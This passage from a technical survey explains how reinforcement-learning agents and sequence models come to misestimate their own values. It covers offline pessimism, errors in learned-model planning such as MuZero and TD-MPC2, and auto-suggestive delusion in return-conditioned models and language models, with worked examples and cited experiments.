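In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) found a similar problem in agents that still collect data. The error in the agents' value estimates varied across tasks, stages of training and even random seeds, so no fixed penalty could cancel it. Cetin and Celiktutan made the penalty proportional to the disagreement between value networks and adjusted its strength during training.

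But a larger penalty isn't always worse. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that it matters more whether the penalty treats equivalent situations alike. They used a simulated arm with its shoulder fixed on the edge of a circle and had it move its hand to the centre. The agent trained with four shoulder positions and was then tested on others. Rotating the scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the correct values are the same for every shoulder position.

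Weltevrede and colleagues trained a network on values that were too low in the same way at every position. It performed almost optimally at new positions, even when the values were too low by ten times the largest possible return. This fits the earlier point that adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the greedy choices unchanged. When the values were too low in different ways at different positions, the network never performed better than it did with consistent errors, and it performed worse as the values got lower.

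Offline data can easily make pessimism uneven, because the recorded actions may differ between positions. One remedy is to train the policy to act the same way in rotated versions of each state. In tests with IQL and CQL, this worked better than adding rotated copies to the dataset.

### Signs and a test

In an agent that collects its own data, signs of this error include a policy that keeps switching between the same few behaviours, a score that falls as the value estimates improve, and a final policy that depends on the starting one. In an offline agent, the signs are values that climb throughout training, a policy that does worse than the one that collected the data, and greedy actions that rarely appear in the data. Strong disagreement between value networks about the chosen action is another warning, but networks can also agree on a wrong value.

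To test for the error, an evaluator can group state-action pairs by how often similar ones appear in the data. For the pairs in each group, the evaluator forces the first action in a simulator, as described earlier, and compares the average return with the Q-value. The test should include actions the agent rejects, because in the worst-case example the only relevant error is in the value of going right. If the errors are much larger for rare actions, lack of data is the likely cause. To confirm this, the evaluator can collect transitions for those actions and retrain with the same settings, which should shrink the errors.

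If nobody can collect new data, the evaluator can retrain the values with the maximum restricted to recorded actions. In the bus-engine example, this lowers the estimated value of keeping a low-mileage engine from 13.53 to 3.45, so most of the original estimate depended on an action missing from the data. The drop doesn't show that the missing action, replacement, is bad, because the best policy requires it to reach the true value of 5.34.

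## Agents that plan with a learned model

An agent's learned model predicts the reward and next state that follow from a given state and action, so the agent may be able to predict the result of an action it hasn't tried. Feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action extends the prediction by one step. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates several courses of action before each move and picks the best. In background planning, it trains its value function on simulated transitions as if they were real.

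A plan usually covers only a few steps, and a value function V estimates the return after that. The planned return has the same form as an n-step return, except that the model predicts the rewards and the final state. V's estimate is usually for a learned policy that takes over after the planned actions. But many agents carry out only the first action and then replan from the state they reach, so the planned return may not describe what they actually do.

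### Three errors in an imagined future

The model may simply be wrong. Suppose the bus manager's model predicts that a low-mileage engine moves to high mileage a quarter of the time, when the true figure is half. Planning with this model still gives the best policy, but the manager expects a low-mileage engine to earn 7.24, and it earns 5.34. (A correct model doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either, since delusional bias can occur even when the agent knows the true transition probabilities.)

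A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return can regularly act on a rare model error. Suppose a model correctly predicts the returns of 999 out of 1,000 possible plans, the best of which has a return of 5. The remaining plan tries to go through a wall and has a return of 0, but the model predicts 10. The average error is only 0.01 per plan, yet a planner that checks all 1,000 will choose the faulty plan every time, while one that checks ten at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. This problem, called model exploitation, resembles maximization bias but involves whole plans instead of single actions, and a more thorough search can make it worse.

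The forecast can also assume the wrong policy. Suppose the manager has a perfect model and a value function that is exact for a policy of never replacing the engine, under which low mileage is worth 3.45 and high mileage is worth 2. The manager plans one step ahead. At high mileage, replacing the engine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45, or about 2.61, which is more than the 2 from keeping it. At low mileage, keeping the engine is still best. The manager therefore follows the best policy and earns 5.34 from a low-mileage engine, but the planned return from that engine is always 3.45.

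### Values learned from impossible states

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, is the classic form of background planning. After each real step, the agent makes extra Q-learning updates using transitions from its model. In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the model predicts states that don't exist or that the agent can't reach.

Their main example is Borderworld, a grid with a border that the agent can't enter and a goal in the centre that gives a reward of 1. A neural network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one cell to the left may predict that it also moves the agent into the border. With γ = 0.9, a cell ten steps from the goal is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. But if all values start at 1, an imagined step into the border has a target of 0.9, so the agent prefers that step to moving towards the goal. Each real attempt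 lowers the estimate a little, and the next planning update raises it again. The agent can never enter the border to learn its value. This is much like extrapolation error, except that the data are missing for a state instead of an action.

Jafferjee and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna. The model ran either forwards, predicting the next state, or backwards, predicting a possible previous state. The updates added up either one reward or several before using an estimated value. Three of these versions can move the value of a real state towards the value of an imagined one. The version that combines a backward model with multi-step updates avoids this, because its imagined steps always lead up to a real state, whose value supplies the target. If the model predicts an earlier state that doesn't exist, that state may get a wrong value, but the algorithm doesn't use that value to update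 any real state.

In Borderworld, where the model had a deliberately added flaw, the three vulnerable versions soon stopped improving, while the exception learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. The results were less uniform on three standard tasks, where the errors came from normal training. With a model trained beforehand on 100,000 transitions, the vulnerable versions did worse than Q-learning on two tasks, but two of the three did better on the third, balancing a pole. Forward and backward models may also differ in accuracy, so these tasks are weaker evidence than Borderworld that impossible states caused the failures.

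Continuing to train the model while the agent acts doesn't reliably correct the model's errors. If the model predicts an impossible state with a high value, the agent tries to reach it and collects data nearby, which may correct the model. If the impossible state has a low value, the agent avoids it and never collects those data.

Errors are less likely in shorter imagined futures. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of producing an impossible state, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten steps and 64% over 50. But an agent that imagines only very short futures loses much of the benefit of planning. With the pre-trained models, an intermediate length worked best in all three tasks. In Puddle World, where the agent must avoid puddles as it crosses a grid, an agent using a backward model limited to one imagined step learned more slowly than one using Q-learning.

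### Checking that a target can be reached

Some planners imagine a distant state to aim for instead of working out every step on the way. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, tested such planners in a grid game. The agent has to avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. An imagined grid with no agent in it is always an impossible target. A grid where the agent has no sword is a possible state, but an agent that already has the sword can't return to it because it can't drop anything.

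About 3% of the generative model's targets didn't exist in the game, and about 5% existed but were out of reach. A single impossible target can ruin a plan. If 8% of targets are impossible and the errors are independent, about a third of five-target chains contain at least one. Choosing the chain that looks best can raise that share, since an impossible shortcut makes a plan look better.

Zhao and colleagues added a network that predicts how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. The network learns by bootstrapping, much as a value function does. The number of steps from one state is 1 plus the number predicted from the next state. It is zero when the agent arrives at the target and infinite if the episode ends first. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, so the planner can reject a target that the agent has almost no chance of reaching in time.

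This check can itself be wrong about unfamiliar targets. If it is trained only on targets that the agent reached, its training data includes no impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generative model's proposals.

With the check, two planners chose impossible targets less often and did better on unfamiliar grids. In a version of Dyna, rejecting next states that the agent couldn't reach in one step made the Q-values more accurate.

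Each check requires another pass through a network, and after a rejection the agent has to imagine a new target or explore at random. A faulty check may also reject good targets and leave the agent with riskier ones. The experiments used small grids where the researchers could calculate which targets were reachable. They also adapted the method to Dreamer, an agent that trains on longer imagined futures, but didn't have enough computing power to produce results.

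### What MuZero's model predicts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, an agent that plans using three networks. The first turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the situation. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, rather than the next observation. The third predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero is trained to predict the quantities that matter for planning, not to reconstruct the screen perfectly.

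MuZero's policy network is a direct form of self-prediction. Before each move, the agent searches a tree of imagined futures, and the network learns to predict how often that search tries each action. The search also uses the network's predictions. In each imagined state, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's estimated value and P is its probability according to the policy network. N is the number of times the search has tried any action in that state, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a weight. An action with a low P gets a small bonus, so the search may hardly explore it.

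He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's learned model on action sequences that the agent would and wouldn't choose. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For the agents' own behaviour, the model predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but its errors grew with each further step. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

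Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the policies the same agents followed later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because that test covered only five steps.

To measure the effect on planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated the value at the end of each plan by random play inside the model. They then compared planning in the learned model with planning in the true game, with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than planning in the true game. With guidance, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network alone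 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning in the true game did, and it did not improve on the policy network in Breakout.

The policy network seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, imagined paths had smaller errors when the policy network guided the search than when it did not. Guiding the search this way gives some protection against model exploitation, but it also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that differs from the agent's usual behaviour.

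### One policy acts and another supplies the values

TD-MPC2 is a planning agent for simulated robots. At each step, it samples many short action sequences, improves the promising ones and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. It also trains a policy network, which supplies candidate action sequences to the planner and the next action used to compute the value function's training target.

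The planner therefore controls the robot and collects the data, while the value function learns to predict the policy network's return. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the learned values with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
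| Humanoid, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues attribute these errors to the mismatch between the policy network and the planner. The policy network learns to prefer actions that the value function overrates, but the planner often chooses better ones, so the agent rarely collects the data that would correct those values. Although the agent keeps collecting new data, its policy network learns much like an offline learner, from actions that another policy chose.

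In one example, the world has six states, two of which end the episode. One of the end states has an inflated value. A planner that starts on the left and looks one step ahead always finds the best route and earns 10. It never visits the overrated end state, so the error remains. If the agent later starts on the right, the inflated value leads it to the worse ending. An ordinary greedy agent would have visited the overrated state early and corrected its value.

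Their repair ties the policy network to the planner. The replay buffer stores the probability distribution μ from which the planner drew each action, and the policy network's training objective gains the term

β log μ(a | s)

This term is higher for actions that the planner was likely to choose, and β sets its strength. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and adds no computation. It greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks, but raised it only slightly on seven dog and humanoid tasks from another benchmark.

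In two tasks, a policy network that only copied the planner, without using the value function to improve, did almost as well. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from avoiding unfamiliar actions. But the constraint also keeps the policy network close to what the planner has already done, including its poor early plans. It sometimes held back early learning, so Lin and colleagues left it off until the Q-values had passed a small threshold.

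### Penalizing uncertain plans

Even with this repair, the planner can still choose a plan because its final state has an inflated value. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, added an uncertainty penalty to Lin and colleagues' method. Several value networks estimate the value of each plan's final state, and the planner replaces V with

V − ηu

where u is the standard deviation of their estimates. The weight η ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is higher when the networks disagree more than they have recently. At the recent average, η is 0.25, so a disagreement of 8 lowers the final value by 2.

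They made two other changes. The value targets include more rewards before the first estimate, and the policy network gives more weight to the planner's actions from high-scoring episodes. The average score rose on eight of the 13 humanoid tasks and fell on the other five. The table shows the two largest gains and the two largest losses.

| Humanoid task | Lin and colleagues' method | With all three changes |
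|---|---|---|
| Balancing, hard version | 98 | 387 |
| Hurdles | 199 | 466 |
| Running | 852 | 658 |
| Sitting, hard version | 821 | 635 |

The penalty seems to matter for both gains. Without it, the scores were 206 for balancing and 296 for hurdles. But the averages come from three training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 for balancing. Starting the extra copying later raised the sitting score to 805, so the penalty may not have caused the loss on that task.

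Boyalakuntla and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut. With the nut size used in training, the method succeeded in 23 of 31 trials, compared with 19 for Lin and colleagues' method. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the study tested only one trained policy for each method. It also didn't measure whether the planned returns became more accurate.

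As in offline learning, the value networks can produce the same wrong value, and the penalty can rule out a good plan just because it is unfamiliar.

### When planning corrects a wrong value

A short plan can prevent a wrong value from causing a wrong action. The manager who overrates keeping a high-mileage engine by 0.24 never replaces one, because the inflated Q-value for keeping it is 4.32 and the Q-value for replacing it is 4.31. If the manager looks one step ahead with a correct model, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.32 ≈ 4.09 for keeping the engine and −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 ≈ 4.31 for replacing it. The manager then replaces the engine, although the Q-values haven't changed.

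Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model and the search are good enough, the worst-case effect of value errors when planning n steps ahead is at most γⁿ⁻¹ times the effect when acting greedily. For three steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed improvement is only 2%. They use the result to explain why TD-MPC2 performs well in some tasks despite large overestimates. Another likely reason is that an error shared by all the plans doesn't affect which one the planner chooses.

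In experiments, complete MuZero agents scored much higher throughout training when they searched than when they followed the policy network directly. He et al. point out that some of this gain may come from the value network, which the search uses at the end of each plan. In their test without a value network, which isolates the model's contribution better, planning still improved on the policy network in two of the three games.

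Planning can also improve the value function if training uses the results. MuZero's value targets add several real rewards to an estimate from a later search, so the search results become part of the next value estimate. TD-MPC2's targets use the policy network's next action rather than the planner's, so its planner can choose well while the value function stays wrong.

### Finding which part of the plan was wrong

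A gap between the planned return and the agent's actual return doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a simulator can restart from a chosen state, an evaluator can use it to replace the imagined parts of the forecast one at a time.

Suppose the bus manager plans one step ahead, and its model's estimate of the chance of moving to high mileage is again a quarter instead of half. The policy network never replaces an engine, and the value function overestimates the policy's return by 1 in both states. The manager plans to keep a low-mileage engine.

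| What follows the decision to keep the engine | Average return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined next state, then the value estimate | 4.68 | |
| Real next state, then the value estimate | 4.35 | −0.33 |
| Real next state, then the policy network acts | 3.45 | −0.90 |
| Real next state, then the manager plans again at each step | 5.34 | +1.89 |

The model makes the forecast 0.33 too high, and the value function adds another 0.90. But the forecast is also calculated as if the manager will never replace an engine, which lowers it by 1.89. An evaluator who compared only the first and last rows would see an underestimate of 0.66 and miss the two overestimates.

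For a longer plan, the second row means carrying out all the planned actions in the simulator without replanning, then adding the discounted value estimate for the state the agent reaches.

To test for model exploitation, the evaluator can compare the first two rows for the chosen plan and for plans drawn at random from the same candidates. If the model is accurate on average for the random plans but overestimates the return of the chosen one, the planner is selecting plans for the model's errors. The evaluator can also increase the number of candidates. Exploitation is likely if the planned return keeps rising while the actual return stays level or falls.

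The evaluator can also run the whole search in the true environment, as He and colleagues did. If the agent then does much better, the learned model was limiting it. If not, the problem may be the value function, the policy network or the amount of search.

Without a simulator, the evaluator can compare the predicted reward for each action with the reward that follows. If the agent replans at every step, this tests only the first step of each plan. The evaluator can check later predictions only when the agent takes the actions it had planned. With MuZero, the comparison has to use rewards, because its hidden states aren't meant to match anything the agent observes.

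## Sequence models that misread their own actions

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. If the sequences record someone's behaviour, some of the items are actions, and the model predicts what that person would do next. A program can turn the model into an agent by carrying out the predicted action, adding the action and its result to the sequence, and running the model again.

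The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on sequences that contain the return still to come, the state and the action at each step. To get good play, the user sets the return to a high number, and the model predicts the action that usually goes with that return in the training data. This is called conditioning on success. The method uses no maximum and no bootstrapping, so it avoids maximization bias and the deadly triad. But the model learned from sequences that other agents produced, so predictions that are accurate for those agents can be wrong about the model's own behavior.

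### Acting on knowledge the model doesn't have

In an auto-suggestive delusion, a model treats its own action as evidence of something the original actor knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a stock trader.

Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and a trader can tell which is about to happen. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. Recordings of the trader show each trade and its profit, but not what the trader knew. A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that half the trades are purchases and that a profit always follows.

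When the model trades by itself, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit with certainty either way. In fact it makes a profit half the time. The trader's purchase was evidence that the price would rise, but the model's purchase is evidence of nothing. For the trader's purchases, the calculation is

P(profit | buy) = P(rise | buy) × 1 + P(fall | buy) × 0 = 1

For the model's own purchases, it should be

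P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) × 1 + P(fall) × 0 = ½

The "do" comes from causal inference. It marks an action chosen without using the hidden fact, so the action doesn't change the probability of a rise.

The error can also build up over time. Ortega and colleagues describe an expert playing five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which one is best. Suppose it first plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

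| Probability of being the best machine | Machine 3 | Each other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After playing, if the choice counts as evidence | 60% | 10% |
| After also seeing no payout | 33% | 17% |
| Correct value, using only the missing payout | 8% | 23% |

The model now rates machine 3 higher than before it played, even though the model lost. It treats its own choice as an expert's, and an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 when it is the best machine as when it is not, so the choice outweighs the loss as evidence. In one of Ortega and colleagues' three sample runs, the model played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. In another run, it also settled on a bad machine. When the calculation ignored the model's own choices and used only the payouts, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end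 of all three runs.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is then part of the text the model reads. A person would normally have written the name because they knew it, so the model may go on to treat Maxwell as the author. The effect should be small when the rest of the text already reveals the relevant fact.

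### Expecting a worse player to take over

Douglas and colleagues also describe predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its next action as if a less competent agent will make its later moves. Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

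The training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they play two more only a quarter of the time, so they win more often after a first heart. Among the winning games, the share that started with a diamond is

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

A model conditioned on success therefore plays a diamond first only a third of the time. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because every winning game in the data that started with a diamond continued that way. The agent therefore always wins after a first diamond, but the model predicts a 0.25 chance of winning. The agent wins two-thirds of its games overall. If it always took the most probable action instead of sampling, it would always start with a heart and win only half.

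In the card game, the agent undervalues a plan that it would carry out perfectly. The bus manager who planned with values for never replacing an engine had a similar problem, but still chose the right action. The card-playing agent's low forecast changes its choice, and it avoids the plan because the plan needs several good moves in a row. This error is roughly the opposite of the overvaluing in delusional bias, where a value can assume later choices that the agent's policy can't make.

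### Conditioning on lucky outcomes

A high return in the recordings may come from luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that appear equally often in the data. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble and never pays exactly 1.

If the user asks for a return of 1, the model looks at the recordings that achieved it. Two-thirds of them used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. The model copies these proportions and earns

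⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The recordings with a return of 1 exclude every time the gamble lost. Action chunks that succeeded only by luck misled critics in the same way. Ortega and colleagues point out that setting a goal is an action, so treating the goal as an observation gives the model false information about the world.

Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of agent can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a recording reached it doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did along the way. Their fix, ESPER, groups recordings so that the group label doesn't help a second network predict the environment's next state. It then trains the agent on each group's average return instead of the individual returns. In the gambling example, each group could contain the recordings of one action, and the return for every gamble would become the average, −2.5.

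The experiments compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and CQL, the offline method that lowers the values of rare actions. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to play in the rightmost column, so stacking four pieces there could win by luck. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent had to build a tile worth 128. The best possible average return is 1 in every task.

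| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the return-conditioned agent reached no more than 0.2. A simpler network conditioned on returns scored 0.24. ESPER must also learn how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is difficult.

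### Why more recordings don't help

In all three examples, the model predicts its training data perfectly. Enlarging a less accurate model, or training it on more recordings of the same kind, would only bring it closer to the same wrong choices. In the game 2048, training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve it.

A model could imitate the stock trader correctly if the recordings included what the trader knew and the model could see the same information when it acted. Imitation also works if the expert had no hidden information. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trained a small language model on recordings of a standard algorithm for choosing between slot machines. The algorithm uses only past choices and rewards, which the model could also see, and the model did about as well.

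### Retraining on the model's own actions

When the stock-trading model makes its own trades and is retrained on the results, it correctly predicts a 50% chance of profit, because its purchases in the new data come before a rise only half the time. It earns no more than before, since it still can't tell which way the price will go.

Retraining also improves the agent's choices in the card game. Each round below retrains the model on the previous agent's games, with wins and losses recorded, and again conditions on success.

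| Training data | Predicted chance of winning after a first diamond | Chance of playing a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| First agent's games | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Second agent's games | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Third agent's games | 100% | 80% | 90% |

One round corrects the forecast, but the agent improves more slowly because it copies the proportions in its winning games, which still include many hearts that won by luck. Repeating the process also reduces the gambling in Paster and colleagues' example, from 33% to 20% and then 11%, which raises the average return from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.61.

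Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, where the only reward is success or failure at the end. It assumes that the first agent has some chance of taking every action and that the model learns each round's data perfectly.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different fix, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and at each point an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's answer but continues from its own action. Ordinary recordings can't replace this expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

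Retraining a model on its own actions requires real outcomes, though not an expert. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data only confirms its delusions. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that repeatedly training a model on its own wrong answers reinforced the errors, although the model could tolerate some of them.

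### Tests on a padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both errors with small transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. In the first test, the player had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches, one flip at a time. The first ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, but the correct settings of the last five varied randomly between games. Experts who knew the full code produced the training data, so the lock always opened once they had made the necessary flips.

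The model could learn the first ten settings but had to guess the rest. Douglas and colleagues compared the model's prediction of whether the lock would open with the true probability, using a measure that is zero when the two match. They then trained it on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures.

| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts | 1.386 | 16.3% |
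| Then trained on its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random attempts | not reported | 0.05% |

For comparison, a model that gives the lock a 100% chance of opening when the true chance is one in four would score 1.386. Retraining removed most of the error but hardly improved play, as in the stock-trading example. The expert data were still useful, because the model trained only on random attempts almost never opened the lock.

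The second test measured predictor-policy incoherence in a model playing tic-tac-toe. Incoherence here means the difference between the model's action probabilities with and without conditioning on a win. The model learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against a random opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Douglas and colleagues recorded 10,000 of its games, retrained it on them and repeated the process.

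| Model | Score, playing first | Score, playing second | Incoherence, playing first | Incoherence, playing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, but incoherence fell and then rose again. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears eventually. But it means the test can't show that less incoherence caused the better play. The model may instead have improved from training on the positions it actually reaches.

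### Evidence from language models

The closest test of auto-suggestive delusion in language models comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer. In some versions, the second question included advice from a fictional second model.

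Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information, since it had produced that answer from the same question. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model wasn't simply copying, since it changed the answer about three-quarters of the time on an easy task where the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one.

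But the effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. In an auto-suggestive delusion, a model fails to distinguish its own actions from those of an informed observer, so this change shouldn't remove the effect. The models may instead have learned to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

Other tests put errors into a model's history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They planted wrong totals in the earlier turns and checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the total it had. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

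This resembles predictor-policy incoherence. A history full of mistakes is evidence that the writer makes mistakes, so a good predictor will predict more of them. But here the model performs worse, whereas the card player only expects to perform worse.

The problem also appears in harder tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Later attempts tended to repeat the structure of the earlier errors, and telling the model about the errors didn't fully solve the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured whether models that usually answered a question correctly still did so after two earlier turns containing errors. The correlation between accuracy with and without the errors was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so initially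 knowing the answer protected some models much more than others.

Models can also recover from an error partway through an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step in a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and gave a wrong answer in 28%. Under a simpler scoring method, the share of wrong answers was 43%, so these figures depend heavily on how researchers classify the responses.

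### What reinforcement learning should remove

After pretraining a model on recorded text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or actions and receives rewards for the results. This provides the kind of data that the retraining theorem requires. If a model learned the card game this way, the reward after a first diamond would reflect its own later moves instead of a random player's. A reward for accuracy would also discourage a model from guessing an author's name and then building on the guess.

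Some results fit this expectation. In the running-total test, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found a substantial loss of accuracy in every model except R1, which was also trained this way. But these models differ from the others in several ways. Sinha and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning was missing from the history and that the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Removing the history also helped models without this training.

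Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried an alternative that takes less compute. They inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. This barely improved performance, even on simple tasks, partly because the artificial mistakes differed from the ones the models made themselves. A model therefore seems to need practice on its own errors.

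Schmied and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly. They gave Gemma 2 models histories of slot-machine choices in which one action appeared many times. The smallest model chose the repeated action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. When the action had appeared up to ten times, reinforcement learning reduced how often it was chosen from 70% to 35%, but the rate stayed high when there were many more repetitions. A random policy had produced these histories, so the test shows that the models tend to copy frequent actions, but this may not be because they believe the earlier player knew which actions were good.

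Reinforcement learning should therefore remove much of both errors in tasks where the model gets plenty of practice and the reward depends on real outcomes. It should help less when a grader can't check the answer, because a confident elaboration of a wrong guess may earn a high reward. Many methods also penalize the model for moving too far from its pretrained predictions, which can preserve some of the errors. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, still tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible.

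Reinforcement learning usually trains only the words and actions a model produces, not its predictions of how the environment will respond, so the model may learn to act well while those predictions stay wrong.

### Checking a particular model

If a model predicts outcomes, an evaluator can compare those predictions with what happens after the original actor's choices and after the model's own. Predictions that are accurate for the actor's choices but too optimistic for the model's suggest an auto-suggestive delusion. To confirm it, the evaluator can give the model the information the actor had, which should make the predictions about as accurate for the model's choices as for the actor's.

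To test for predictor-policy incoherence, the evaluator can force each possible first action and let the model play on. In the card game, this would show that the model always wins after playing a diamond first, although it predicts a 25% chance of winning. To test a return-conditioned agent, the evaluator should run it with several target returns and compare each target with the average return it achieves. If the agent falls short, the evaluator can replay the actions in the high-return recordings from the same starting states, with new random outcomes, to see how many of those returns depended on luck.

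These checks are harder with a language model, because it may be impossible to tell what the writers of its training text knew. An evaluator can still ask the model the same question with its earlier answer visible, hidden or credited to someone else. Running this test on one model before and after reinforcement learning would measure what the training changed, which comparisons between different models can't isolate.

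## How well language-model agents predict their own success and behaviour

If an agent's only reward is 1 for completing a task, and rewards are not discounted, its expected return is its probability of success. A researcher can ask a language model to estimate this probability in words before, during or after it attempts the task, then compare the estimate with the outcome.

### Calibration and discrimination

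One result can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of success was right, so researchers collect forecasts over many tasks. The forecasts are calibrated if the model succeeds at 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate if the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it succeeds at than to those it fails.

Suppose an agent succeeds at four tasks out of ten. Here are three invented sets of forecasts:

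| Forecasts | Average forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every task | 40% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the four successes, 80% for the six failures | 84% | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
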